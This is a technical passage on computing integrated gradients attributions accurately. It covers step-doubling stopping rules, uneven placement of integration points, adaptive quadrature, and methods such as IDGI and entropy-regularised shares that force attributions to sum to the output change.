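The number of steps needed can depend on the layer where attribution begins. If it begins at an internal layer, the path runs straight between that layer's values for the baseline and for the input, and only later layers can make the gradient vary along it. If the only later layer is a linear one that produces the logit, the gradient is constant and a single step is exact. However, the attributions are then to internal units rather than to the original features.

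These mechanisms don't show why a particular model behaves as it does. Wang and Atanasova write that Qwen's slow convergence "may be caused by architectural differences", but they don't test this. A longer path from the baseline, a larger change in the output or low-precision arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Dividing each gap by the output difference and repeating the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic would help distinguish these explanations. Likewise, "highly nonlinear" is a plausible reason for the 1,000 steps in the translation example, but Sundararajan and colleagues don't measure the nonlinearity.

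The number of steps needed also varies between inputs to the same model. On the gene-expression data in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, the largest completeness gap for ordinary integrated gradients was about 211,000 times the smallest. Some of the smallest gaps are probably small because errors happened to cancel, so the ratio exaggerates how much harder some inputs are to integrate than others. Still, the gap for one input is weak evidence about the gap for another.

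### A stopping procedure

Since no formula gives the right number in advance, a practical approach is to increase it until both the sum and the individual attributions settle. Let Aᵢ(m) be the attribution of feature i with m steps. The relative change after a doubling is

r = Σᵢ |Aᵢ(2m) − Aᵢ(m)| / Σᵢ |Aᵢ(2m)|

The procedure is as follows:

1. Turn off dropout, use 32-bit arithmetic if possible, and compute the output difference.
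2. Choose a limit for the relative gap, a limit for r and a maximum number of steps. Limits of 1% are reasonable for attributions that will be quoted as numbers.
3. Compute the attributions with a starting number of steps, such as 32.
4. Double the number of steps, then calculate the new gap and r.
5. If both are within their limits, stop and report the latest attributions with the rule, the number of steps, the gap and r. Otherwise, return to step 4.
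6. If the next doubling would exceed the maximum, stop and report that the calculation did not converge, along with the last gap and r.

The limits should suit the intended use, and anyone quoting a single feature's attribution should also limit how much it changes as the number of steps increases. If the output difference is close to zero, it is better to divide the gap by the sum of the absolute attributions.

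An absolute limit on the gap can be too loose when the output difference is small. In one of Achara and colleagues' examples, the output difference being explained was only 0.0026, so a gap of 0.01 would have been nearly four times as large. Their actual gap was 0.000011, or about 0.4% of the difference.

For the earlier function F = x₁ + x₁(x₁ − x₂), on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gap is always zero, so stopping depends only on r. With the left rule, a starting count of 8 and limits of 1%, r is 3.2% after the first doubling, 1.6% after the second and 0.8% after the third, so the procedure stops at 64 steps. The attributions change from 1.438 and −0.438 at 8 steps to 1.492 and −0.492 at 64, close to the exact values of 1.5 and −0.5.

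Both tests can pass once by luck. Requiring them to pass after two consecutive doublings gives more protection, but takes up to twice as many gradients.

If the procedure fails with a small r but a large gap, the cause is probably one that more steps will not remove, such as a mismatch in the target output.

The total computation depends on whether a rule can reuse its earlier points. This table counts every gradient for a run that starts with 32 steps and stops at 256:

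| Rule | New gradients when going from m to 2m steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | m | 256 |
| Trapezoid | m | 257 |
| Midpoint | 2m | 480 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 2m | 480 |

A run that repeatedly doubles the number of steps from m₀ to M takes M gradients with the left or right rule and M + 1 with the trapezoid rule. The midpoint and Gauss–Legendre rules take m₀ + 2m₀ + … + M = 2M − m₀, which is almost twice as many. The midpoint rule can reuse all its points if the number of steps triples each time. Software can reuse gradients by keeping a running weighted sum instead of storing each one.

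Captum users can average the left and midpoint results, as described earlier, each time they double the number of steps. Reaching M steps this way also takes M gradients in total.

The trapezoid rule can reuse earlier points, which makes it a good choice for ReLU networks if the software passes the linear-model test of its weights. On a smooth network, Gauss–Legendre may converge after so few points that recomputing them hardly matters. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* reports about 0.003 seconds per additional step. At that speed, the trapezoid run in the table would take roughly 0.7 seconds per text and the Gauss–Legendre run 1.4 seconds.

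For a large dataset, users can run the procedure on a random sample to find a number of steps that works for most inputs. They can then check the gap on each remaining input and use more steps where the gap is too large. The gap measures only the error in the sum of the attributions, so the sample should be large enough to show how often individual attributions have not settled at the chosen number of steps.

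## Placing steps where the gradient changes

Doubling the number of steps adds points equally to stretches where the gradient is constant and stretches where it changes. A constant stretch needs only one point, so the same number of gradient evaluations can give a smaller error if more of them are placed where the gradient changes.

### Dividing a fixed number of steps

Cut the path into K intervals, and give interval k, of length Lₖ, its own number of equal steps, mₖ. As shown earlier, the left rule misses an area of about g′h²/2 in a step of width h, where g is the integrand. Over the whole interval these areas add up to h/2 times the change in g from one end to the other. Since h = Lₖ/mₖ, the size of the interval's error is about cₖ/mₖ, with

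cₖ = (Lₖ/2) × |change in g across interval k|

An extra step in interval k reduces its error by about cₖ/mₖ². If this reduction is larger in one interval than in another, moving a step between them lowers the total error. At the best allocation cₖ/mₖ² is therefore the same everywhere, which means that mₖ is proportional to √cₖ. With m steps in all,

mₖ = m√cₖ / Σⱼ √cⱼ

and the interval errors add up to (Σₖ √cₖ)²/m.

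Suppose there are 36 steps for four intervals of equal length with c = 9, 1, 1 and 1:

| Allocation | Steps in each interval | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 1.33 |
| Proportional to c | 27, 3, 3, 3 | 1.33 |
| Proportional to √c | 18, 6, 6, 6 | 1.00 |

Allocating steps in proportion to c gives the same total error as spacing them equally, KΣcⱼ/m, because each of the K intervals contributes Σcⱼ/m. Allocating them in proportion to √c can reduce this total by a factor of at most K, and the reduction reaches K only when a single interval causes all the error.

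As the intervals shrink, the rule approaches a density of points proportional to √|g′(α)|, which gives every step the same error. *Adaptive mesh point selection for the efficient solution of scalar IVPs* (2016) derives a similar condition for differential equations solved step by step from a known starting value. The best points make the bound on the local error equal in every step, and the gain is large when one part of the interval is much harder to solve than the rest.

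The midpoint and trapezoid rules have errors proportional to 1/m² on smooth integrands, so by the same argument the number of steps should be proportional to the cube root of c. For these rules, c depends on how much the slope of g changes.

All features share the same integration points, so for a real network the change in g becomes a sum of absolute changes over the features. The change in the output can't replace this sum, because it equals the area under the summed integrand and so reflects the integrand's height. A logit that rises steeply but linearly has a large output change but a constant gradient, so one step integrates it exactly. The output can also stay flat while the gradients of individual features change and cancel in the sum.

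### Probing the output first

Measuring the output takes much less computation than measuring the gradient, however, and *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) allocates steps based on the output. The method first cuts the path into equal intervals, runs the network forward at each boundary, and assigns steps to each interval in proportion to the square root of the absolute change in the class probability. It then applies ordinary integrated gradients with equal steps inside each interval and adds up the results.

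They illustrate the idea with the image classifier InceptionV3 and a photograph of an American chameleon. The probability of the correct class is 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and 0.89 at the input. If the probability starts at 0 and the last 0.06 is spread evenly over the other three quarters, their method assigns about 68 of 100 steps to the first quarter and 10 or 11 to each of the others. Allocating steps in proportion to the change itself would assign 93 to the first quarter and 2 to each of the others.

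Bhat and Raychowdhury chose the square root after finding that proportional allocation left almost no steps for the flat intervals. They did not derive it from an error formula. They justify allocating steps by the output on the grounds that gradients are larger where the output is steep, but this concerns the gradient's size rather than how much it changes. Using the output still makes sense for a probability that rises once and levels off. The slope of such a curve grows and then shrinks as the curve climbs, so the gradient changes most where the output does.

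On ImageNet photographs, the method needed 2.7 times fewer steps than equal spacing to reduce the completeness gap to 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer to reduce it to 0.005. For an image whose probability rises by 0.89, those gaps are 2.2% and 0.6% of the rise. Running times on a graphics processor fell by nearly the same factors, 2.6 and 3.6. The extra forward passes took 0.2% to 3.2% of the total time. Their number depends only on the number of intervals, so they take up a larger share of the time in shorter runs.

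Using more intervals reduced the gap up to eight intervals. Beyond that, the gap grew again because some intervals received hardly any steps. The square root weakens this effect but cannot prevent it. An interval with the same probability at both ends gets no steps, even if the probability rises and falls in between. The attributions then omit that part of the path. Giving every interval at least one step prevents this.

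The paper's formula for equal spacing also sums one gradient too many, the miscount described earlier. This probably matters little for equal spacing, because the extra gradient is at the input, where the probability is nearly flat. If the code repeats the mistake inside every interval, the method's true advantage could be larger than reported.

### One set of points for each model

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* measures the change in the gradient directly. To avoid repeating this computation for every image, its method, RiemannOpt, finds one set of points for a model and reuses it for all inputs.

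The calculation starts with 200 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 128 equally spaced positions on each path. For each feature, it approximates g′ by dividing the difference between the integrands at neighbouring positions by the distance between those positions. It then averages the absolute values over all features and photographs, so changes of opposite sign in different features don't cancel. Powell's method, a numerical search, uses the resulting curve of average |g′(α)| to look for the points that minimise the left rule's error bound, ½Σ|g′(αₖ)|hₖ², where hₖ is the width of step k.

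This preparation takes 200 × 128 = 25,600 gradients. The paper tests the points on about 40,000 photographs, so the preparation adds less than one gradient per photograph.

For a straight path through InceptionV3, the curve peaks near α = 0.1. The paper attributes this to training on images with randomly altered brightness, which would make the network good at recognising dark pictures, but it doesn't test the explanation. The curves it plots for several individual photographs have similar shapes, which is the main evidence that one set of points suits most images.

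The table shows the mean relative gap for three kinds of path, with the method's default points and with optimised ones.

| Path and points | 16 samples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, default | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Straight, optimised | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur, default | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur, optimised | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
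| Guided, default | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| Guided, optimised | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

On the straight path, optimisation cuts the gap by 43% at 16 samples and by less than 2% at 128. The large gains come at sample counts where the gap is still far too big to accept. A user who wants a gap of 5% would need more than 128 samples with either set of points, and nothing in the table suggests that the optimised set would need fewer than the other.

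The two straight-path rows also converge at different rates. The optimised gap roughly halves with each doubling, consistent with a 1/m rate, while the default gap shrinks by a factor of 2.5 in the last doubling. This is possibly because errors cancel along the path. With equal steps, the left rule's error is approximately h/2 times the difference between the integrand's values at the two ends of the path. If the output is flat at both ends, this difference is small, and the error made while the integrand rises largely cancels the error made while it falls. Unequal steps disrupt this cancellation, and the error bound that RiemannOpt minimises doesn't account for it because the bound adds up absolute values. The trapezoid rule would remove this part of the error for any spacing, so optimised points might do better with trapezoid weights, which the paper doesn't try.

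The blur path starts from a heavily blurred version of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Most of the gradient change occurs late, near α = 0.8, when the details appear. On this path, 16 optimised points leave a gap of 0.269, about the same as 64 default points. The paper bases its claim that users can cut computation by up to a factor of four on this result. Optimising the points still helps at 128 points, where it reduces the gap from 0.114 to 0.041.

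Optimised points help little on guided paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) builds its path step by step, each time moving only the pixels with small gradients towards their final values, so changing the sample positions also changes the path. RiemannOpt assumes a fixed path, and its paper suggests that this mismatch explains the weak result. Neither set of points comes close to converging. The gap is still 61% with 128 samples, and with optimised points it is lower at 16 samples than at 64.

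The paper also reports insertion scores, which test whether the highest-ranked pixels matter to the classifier. The test starts with a blurred photograph and restores the original pixels in groups, largest attributions first. It records the probability of the class after each group, and the score is the area under the resulting curve, so a higher score means that the top pixels restored the prediction sooner. RiemannOpt raised these scores by up to 20%, with noticeable gains for straight and blur paths.

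### More steps for difficult baselines

The step budget can also be split unevenly across separate integrals. Achara and colleagues averaged one explanation over 128 baselines, using 2,048 points for five of them and 512 for each of the others.

The total was 27.9% of the 262,144 gradients needed to use 2,048 points for every baseline. This compares point counts, not accuracy or running time. Achara and colleagues did not run the uniform calculation, and they state that its accuracy is unknown. Their total also excludes earlier runs and diagnostic checks, including any work done to identify the difficult baselines.

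They don't give an explicit rule for choosing the five. Since they checked each baseline's gap separately, they probably refined the ones with the largest gaps. This would miss a baseline whose large errors cancel. They also require attributions to agree at two resolutions, which offers some protection.

Quadrupling the points for a few baselines makes sense if the error limit applies to each one, because with a 1/m error the number of points must then be proportional to c. To minimise the average error over all 128 baselines, use of the square-root rule would instead give a baseline with four times the usual c only twice the usual number of points.

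### Splitting intervals until two estimates agree

Adaptive quadrature is a long-established general method for putting points where an integrand is difficult. It estimates the error on each interval and subdivides those where the error is too large. Gonnet (2010), in *A Review of Error Estimation in Adaptive Quadrature*, counts more than 20 distinct algorithms and describes two main designs. The first halves any interval whose estimated error exceeds a tolerance, then treats each half in the same way. The second repeatedly halves the interval with the largest estimated error until the total across all intervals is below the tolerance.

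The error estimate usually comes from comparing two approximations. A routine from 1962 applied Simpson's rule, which fits a parabola through three samples, first to a whole interval and then to each half. If the two results agreed closely enough, it accepted the finer one.

This works well on the earlier network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 3, whose integrand is 3 up to α = 1/3 and 0 afterwards. The software first samples the integrand at α = 0, ½ and 1. The trapezoid rule gives 1.5 with one step and 0.75 with two, and because these estimates differ, the software halves the path. The samples at ½, ¾ and 1 are all zero, so it stops dividing the right half. It halves the left half again because the jump is there.

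Every round adds two gradients and halves the interval around the jump. After 21 gradients, the two estimates differ by less than 0.0015, and the attribution is 1.0005 (the exact value is 1). The ordinary trapezoid rule gives the same answer with 1,024 equal steps and 1,025 gradients.

The gradient of a real network jumps far more than once along a path. The exact attributions for the smallest of Sotoudeh and Thakur's image classifiers required about 2,600 segments per path. Locating the boundaries between segments by repeated halving would take several gradient evaluations per boundary, more in total than the exact calculation needs. Adaptive quadrature can save work on such a network only if a few large jumps or steep stretches cause most of the error.

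Gonnet points out that these algorithms would always converge with exact error estimates, so any failure comes from the estimate. For the 1962 routine, the difference between the two Simpson results is about 15 times the error of the finer one if the integrand's fourth derivative is nearly constant. Later software divided the difference by 15 to get a sharper estimate. Dividing by 15 would be a mistake on a ReLU network, because the error of the finer result can be twice the difference where the gradient jumps.

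As with step doubling, two estimates can also agree because both missed the same feature. For the steep sigmoid F(x) = sigmoid(100(x − 0.1)), the gradients at 0, ½ and 1 are all close to zero. The trapezoid estimates with one and two intervals are 0.0023 and 0.0011, so a routine with a tolerance of 0.01 stops after three gradient evaluations and returns an attribution of 0.001 instead of 1.

Unlike most integration problems, integrated gradients has a known exact value to check each interval against. By the same reasoning as for completeness, the exact integral of the summed integrand over any interval equals the output at its end minus the output at its start. Computing an interval's completeness gap takes no additional passes if its ends are among the sampled positions, because each gradient calculation already includes a forward pass. In the sigmoid example this gap is about −0.999, so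 the routine would continue. A local gap can still be zero when features' errors cancel, so this check supplements the comparison of attributions rather than replacing it.

### Many integrands and parallel hardware

Classical routines integrate one function at a time, but a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels requires integrating 150,528 functions at the same sample points. The software has to combine their error estimates into one number before it can choose which interval to split. The Python library SciPy has a routine for such problems, `quad_vec`, which lets users measure the error by its largest component or by its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

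The choice of norm affects when the calculation stops. If the two estimates differ by 0.00001 for every one of the 150,528 features, the largest disagreement is 0.00001 and the Euclidean norm is 0.0039, but the absolute disagreements add up to 1.5, and a probability can change by at most 1. The sum is more suitable for reporting a total over a region of the image, and the maximum for reporting a single pixel. With the maximum, the feature that is hardest to integrate also determines the points used for all the others.

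SciPy's default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁸ is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. A user with a 32-bit network would have to relax it, or the routine might keep splitting intervals because of rounding error, up to its default limit of 10,000 subintervals.

Adaptive quadrature is also hard to run in parallel, because each new set of positions depends on the previous gradients. The 21 gradients in the ReLU example take ten successive rounds, nine of them with only two gradients. In ten rounds, a graphics processor that handles 16 positions at once could compute gradients at 160 equally spaced positions. Splitting every interval with a large error in the same round fills the batches better, but the rounds still have to run one after another. Different photographs also need different positions and numbers of rounds, which makes them awkward to process together.

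Bhat and Raychowdhury designed their method around this constraint. All the forward probes can run in one batch and all the gradients in another, because the method allocates the steps before it calculates any gradients. They contrast this with guided paths, where each step depends on the previous one, so a single input can't use a larger batch. RiemannOpt goes further and sets all its steps before the image is given, so it can't adapt them to individual inputs.

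### Smaller gaps and better attributions

Neither Bhat and Raychowdhury nor the RiemannOpt paper reports a comparison with the trapezoid, midpoint or Gauss–Legendre rule as another way to reduce the error. Bhat and Raychowdhury compare their method only with an equally spaced Riemann sum. The RiemannOpt paper derives its method for the left rule, but its experiments run each path method's original code with default settings, and the paper doesn't name the rule that code uses.

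Uneven placement would probably still help on paths that saturate early, even with a different integration rule. Equal spacing puts 25% of the points in the first quarter of the path, Gauss–Legendre puts about a third there, and the square-root allocation in the chameleon example puts about 68% there. Uneven placement can also be combined with a change of rule, since the trapezoid rule works inside each interval with at most one more gradient.

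Bhat and Raychowdhury compare their factor of 3.6 with a speed-up of at most 1.7 for Sotoudeh and Thakur's work. The factor of 1.7 matches the 40% saving that Sotoudeh and Thakur found when they replaced a one-sided rule with the trapezoid rule. They measured that saving by the error of the attributions, but the factor of 3.6 refers to the completeness gap, so the figures don't show which change improves attributions more.

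The results for the two placement methods also differ, though both come from tests with InceptionV3 on ImageNet. Bhat and Raychowdhury's advantage grows as the required gap gets smaller, while RiemannOpt's disappears as samples are added. This may be because Bhat and Raychowdhury's method chooses points for each image and RiemannOpt uses points chosen for an average image. Different measures of the gap or differences in the code could also explain it, and neither paper tests both methods on the same images.

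Success measured by the gap has a more basic limitation, because errors of different features can cancel in it. A scheme that places points according to the output is tuned to the sum of all the features' integrands and can neglect everything that cancels there. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 4x₁) + 8(x₁ − x₂)ReLU(x₁ − ¼)

on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first quarter and then stays there. The gradient is constant over that first quarter. After it, the integrands of the two features grow steadily in opposite directions. With 16 steps, four intervals, the left rule and at least one step per interval, the results are:

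| Allocation | Steps in each quarter | x₁ | x₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By change in output | 13, 1, 1, 1 | 2.50 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Equal | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.06 | −2.06 | 0 |
| By error in each quarter | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.10 | −2.10 | 0 |
| Exact | | 3.25 | −2.25 | 0 |

Allocating steps by the output makes the error in each attribution four times as large as with equal spacing, yet the completeness gap is zero in both cases. The function is contrived, and nobody has measured how often trained networks behave this way. RiemannOpt is less susceptible to this problem because it places points using each feature's own gradient, although its main results are still measured by the completeness gap.

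Insertion scores don't establish how close a sum is to its integral either, because they depend only on the order of the pixels. An error that scales every attribution equally doesn't change them. The RiemannOpt paper acknowledges that the score was not designed to measure this, but assumes that the true attributions would generally score better than inaccurate ones.

Results from Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, cast doubt on that assumption. They mainly propose a different attribution method, which multiplies each gradient by the output's rate of change. To compute it efficiently, they run the network at 50 equally spaced positions, then distribute 50 gradient evaluations in proportion to the growth of the logit. In one example, 31 of the 50 evaluations fall in the first fifth of the path.

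Walker and colleagues also tried this placement on ordinary integrated gradients, with the classifier ResNet-101. The insertion score rose from 0.513 to 0.532. The deletion score, which tracks the probability as the top-ranked pixels turn black and should be low, fell from 0.167 to 0.146. They concluded that the placement doesn't meaningfully improve ordinary integrated gradients. They allocate samples in proportion to the output's growth, without a square root, and round to whole numbers. An interval with less than 1% of the total growth therefore gets no samples, so the estimate can omit part of the integral.

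A larger comparison on the same classifier included a variant that stops the path once the output reaches 90% of its final value. Leaving out the rest of the path, where the output is saturated, improved both scores. The insertion score rose from 0.498 for ordinary integrated gradients to 0.535, and the deletion score fell from 0.181 to 0.148. A placement scheme that undersamples the saturated part could improve the scores in the same way without bringing the attributions any closer to their exact values.

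A direct test would give every scheme the same number of gradient evaluations and compare its attributions for each feature with exact integrals or a sum over thousands of equal steps. Walker and colleagues measured pixel-level errors against a run with many more steps, but only for their own method. None of these papers reports such a test for ordinary integrated gradients.

The step-doubling check also works with unevenly spaced points if users keep the intervals fixed and double the steps in each one. A second comparison with equally spaced points is worthwhile because an interval with only one step still has only two after doubling.

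## Methods whose attributions add up at any number of steps

Better rules, more steps and better-placed steps all shrink the completeness gap by making the integration more accurate. A method can also close the gap without integrating accurately. Two forward passes give the exact change in output across any step of the path. If a method splits each change among the features in shares that add up to 1, the attributions sum to the output difference even with a single step.

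Let p₀, p₁, …, pₘ be points on the path, from the baseline p₀ to the input pₘ, and let vᵢ(pₖ) be feature i's share of the change across the step that starts at pₖ. The attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = Σₖ vᵢ(pₖ) × (F(pₖ₊₁) − F(pₖ))

Summing the attributions over all features gives F(x) − F(x′), because the shares add up to 1 at every step and the intermediate outputs cancel. This holds for any choice of shares, sensible or not.

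### Shares proportional to squared gradients

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), the method in the *IDGI* paper, takes the gradient g at the start of each step and sets

vᵢ = gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²

It needs the same m gradients as the left rule, plus one forward pass at the input.

The formula is undefined where the gradient is zero. For F(x) = ReLU(x − ½) with baseline 0, input 1 and one step, the gradient at the start is 0 but the output rises by ½, so the share is 0/0. Software that skips this step leaves a gap of −½. Otherwise, the gap is zero except for rounding error.

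The paper justifies squared gradients geometrically. The output rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, which the paper calls the important direction. A step along the path usually points elsewhere, so one can split it into a move along the gradient that produces the step's whole change in output and a second move that leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary integrated gradients includes both moves. The paper's method omits the second, whose direction it calls the noise direction, because that move doesn't contribute to the change in output.

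For the earlier function F = x₁ + x₁(x₁ − x₂), the gradient halfway along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (1.5, −0.5). Increasing each feature by a small amount h from there raises the output by h. The left rule attributes 1.5h to x₁ and −0.5h to x₂, while IDGI attributes 0.9h and 0.1h. The paper regards the difference, 0.6h for x₁ and −0.6h for x₂, as noise.

Whether it is noise is debatable. The two amounts cancel in the sum, but raising x₂ alone lowers the output at this point. IDGI gives x₂ positive credit because moving in the important direction lowers x₂, even though x₂ rises along the path. More generally, if the output rises at every step, IDGI cannot give any feature a negative attribution.

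### A different limit

On this path the output equals α, so it rises at a constant rate of 1. As the steps shrink, IDGI's attribution of x₂ approaches

∫₀¹ α²/((1 + α)² + α²) dα = ½ − ¼ ln 5 ≈ 0.098

and that of x₁ approaches ½ + ¼ ln 5 ≈ 0.902. The exact integrated gradients are 1.5 and −0.5.

| Steps | Integrated gradients, left rule | IDGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1.250, −0.250 | 0.950, 0.050 |
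| 4 | 1.375, −0.375 | 0.927, 0.073 |
| 100 | 1.495, −0.495 | 0.903, 0.097 |
| Limit | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.902, 0.098 |

The gap is zero in every row for both methods. With one step, they give the same attributions, which differ from the exact integrated gradients by 0.5 and from IDGI's own limit by about 0.1. So each IDGI attribution still has a numerical error. This error doesn't show up in the gap, but it can be detected by doubling the number of steps and comparing the attributions.

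The two methods also differ on linear models, where integrated gradients has no numerical error. For F = 2x₁ + x₂ on the same path, integrated gradients gives 2 and 1, while IDGI divides the total of 3 in the ratio 4 to 1 and gives 2.4 and 0.6. F is the sum of x₁ and x₁ + x₂, for which IDGI gives (1, 0) and (1, 1). These add up to (2, 1), not (2.4, 0.6), so IDGI does not satisfy linearity. The paper acknowledges this but argues that people usually want to explain one complex network, not a linear combination of models.

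IDGI's shares depend on the gradient but not on how far each feature moves. For F = x₁ + x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), it gives each feature ½ even though x₂ never changes. This could be an advantage for images, because integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives a black pixel zero, even if that pixel's darkness identifies the object.

IDGI's attributions depend on the units each feature is recorded in, which is a drawback for features such as age and income that, unlike pixels, don't share a scale. If x₂ in F = 2x₁ + x₂ is recorded in units a tenth as large, its value goes from 1 to 10 and its gradient from 1 to 0.1. Integrated gradients still gives attributions of 2 and 1, but IDGI's change to about 2.99 and 0.01.

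### When only the total matters

Sometimes only the total change in output over part of the path is needed, without dividing it among features. Subtracting the output at the start of that part from the output at its end gives this change exactly, so no approximation is needed.

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, uses this to attribute the probability of a word to the layers of a language model. A transformer updates a vector, the hidden state, at each layer, and its last stage turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). IG-Lens also applies that last stage to the hidden states of selected layers. Its path runs from a baseline vector through these states in order, and each selected layer is assigned the change in probability over the segment that ends at its hidden state.

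The software divides each segment into m steps and adds up the observed changes. The intermediate values cancel, so m has no effect on the result. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Nguyen got the same total to floating-point accuracy with 4 steps as with 64, without calculating any gradients. Summing gradients along the segments left a gap of order 1/m at small step counts.

The attributions equal the differences in probability between neighbouring chosen layers. In Nguyen's example, a model answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi. For the token "capital", layer 12 gets 0.959 of a total probability change of 1.000, and layer 14 gets −0.081. But layer 12 is the first layer chosen, so its attribution includes all the change from the baseline to that layer. Choosing an earlier layer as well could move much of the 0.959 to that earlier layer.

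Exactness also has a drawback, which Nguyen acknowledges. Applying the last stage directly to a hidden state leaves out what later layers would have done with it, so a layer's credit is the extra probability that can be read from its state, not its total effect on the answer.

Dividing a segment's total among the components of the hidden state is a separate problem. Nguyen gives IDGI's shares as gᵢΔᵢ/Σⱼ gⱼΔⱼ, where Δᵢ is the change in feature i over the step, but the IDGI paper uses a squared-gradient formula. The difference doesn't affect the layer totals, but it would affect a division among features. In the worked example, Nguyen's shares are 1 + α and −α. The resulting attributions match the left rule exactly and converge to 1.5 and −0.5, so two methods can divide the same output changes with no gap and still have different limits. Nguyen's shares can also become very large when the denominator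 is close to zero.

### Entropy-regularised shares

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose another division (ERIG for short):

vᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The temperature τ controls how even the shares are. A very small τ gives nearly everything to the feature with the largest gradient, and a very large τ gives every feature about the same. The formula comes from maximizing the entropy of the shares, which makes them as even as possible, while keeping the share-weighted average of the squared gradients at or above a chosen minimum.

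Myana and colleagues even out the shares mainly for stability, because an imperceptible change to an image can alter its heatmap drastically without changing the prediction. They split the resulting change in an attribution into two parts, one from the change in the output's rate of increase and one from the change in the shares. Their bound on the second part is proportional to 1/τ. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, so for ReLU networks it applies to a smoothed version of the network.

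In the worked example, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ approach 0.87 and 0.13 as the number of steps grows if τ is 1, and 0.66 and 0.34 if τ is 3. With larger τ, both limits move toward ½. The completeness gap is zero for every τ, so it is no basis for choosing τ. Myana and colleagues chose 3 after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000.

Here are some of their results for the image classifier ResNet101, with 200 steps:

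| Method | Insertion score (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Largest change in map (lower is better) | Largest relative change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.489 | 0.162 | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

The last two columns come from making small random changes to the image. The first depends on the scale of the attributions, so it favors methods that produce smaller numbers. The second divides by the size of the whole attribution map and by the relative size of the change to the image.

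The stability may be partly due to the shares being almost equal. If no gradient is larger than 0.1, then with τ = 3 the largest share exceeds the smallest by at most about 0.3%. Every pixel then gets nearly the same amount, which hardly changes when the image does. This common amount also makes the whole map larger, which lowers the relative measure.

Equal shares also give nonzero attributions to features that don't affect the network's output. For F = x₁ with an unused second input, on a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), ERIG with τ = 3 attributes 0.42 to the unused input, while integrated gradients and IDGI both attribute 0.

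Myana and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies each share by the sign of the gradient. It raised the overlap with the object on all six ImageNet classifiers but lowered the insertion scores. The signed shares generally don't add up to 1, so this version no longer guarantees a zero gap. In the worked example with τ = 3, the attributions would be 0.66 and −0.34, for a gap of −0.68.

### Rescaling ordinary attributions

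The simplest way to make the attributions add up is to compute them as usual, then multiply each by the output difference divided by their sum. This removes the gap but does not change the ratios between attributions.

For F = x₁ + x₂² on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both exact attributions are 1. The left rule with two steps gives 1 and 0.5. Rescaling turns these into 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to the correct total of 2, but x₁ still appears twice as important as x₂, and its attribution, which was exact, is now a third too high. Rescaling corrects the attributions when they are all off by the same factor, as with the loan network, where the left rule made both 10% too small. A user can't tell from the gap alone which situation applies.

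Another method splits the gap evenly, correcting every feature by the same amount. *FastSHAP* (2021) does this for estimates of Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. The paper proves that the correction brings the estimates closer to the true values in straight-line distance, unless the gap is zero. The proof relies only on knowing the sum of the true values, so it also applies to integrated gradients.

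The improvement is usually tiny. The sum of squared errors falls by δ²/n, and each attribution moves by |δ|/n, which was about a millionth in the earlier image classifier example. Individual attributions can also become less accurate, as the attribution to x₁ does in the last example, where the even split gives 1.25 and 0.75.

*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) instead gives more of the correction to the estimates with higher variance. For integrated gradients, the change after doubling the number of steps could be used in place of the variance. In the example, going from two steps to four leaves x₁ at 1 and moves x₂ from 0.5 to 0.75, so x₂ would get the whole correction and end up at exactly 1. But a correction based on the gap doesn't fix errors that cancel in the sum.

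The same limitation applies to methods that constrain their estimates to add up to the correct total. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) imposes this constraint when fitting its estimates, so they add up however few samples it uses, but the individual values still depend on the samples.

Anyone who rescales attributions should report the gap measured before rescaling, because rescaling sets it to zero. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports only raw attributions, which avoids this problem.

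### Evidence that would favour the new methods

A method that doesn't converge to integrated gradients may still be a better guide to what a network uses, and this is the case its proponents make. The IDGI paper added the method to ordinary, guided and blur integrated gradients on 11 ImageNet classifiers, using at least 33,000 images for each. The insertion score improved in all 33 combinations. For InceptionV3 and ordinary integrated gradients, it rose from 0.348 to 0.478. (The next section returns to these results through a reproducibility study.)

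In the IDGI paper, IDGI improved localisation on every classifier, but Myana and colleagues found that it overlapped least with objects of all the methods they tested. Different thresholds probably explain much of the disagreement. The F1 scores in the IDGI paper use the best threshold for each heatmap, while Myana and colleagues averaged over fixed thresholds from 5% to 95% of the normalised range. A map with a few extreme pixels scores badly at most fixed thresholds, even if it ranks the pixels well. Overlap with the object is also weak evidence about what the network uses, because a network can rely on the background.

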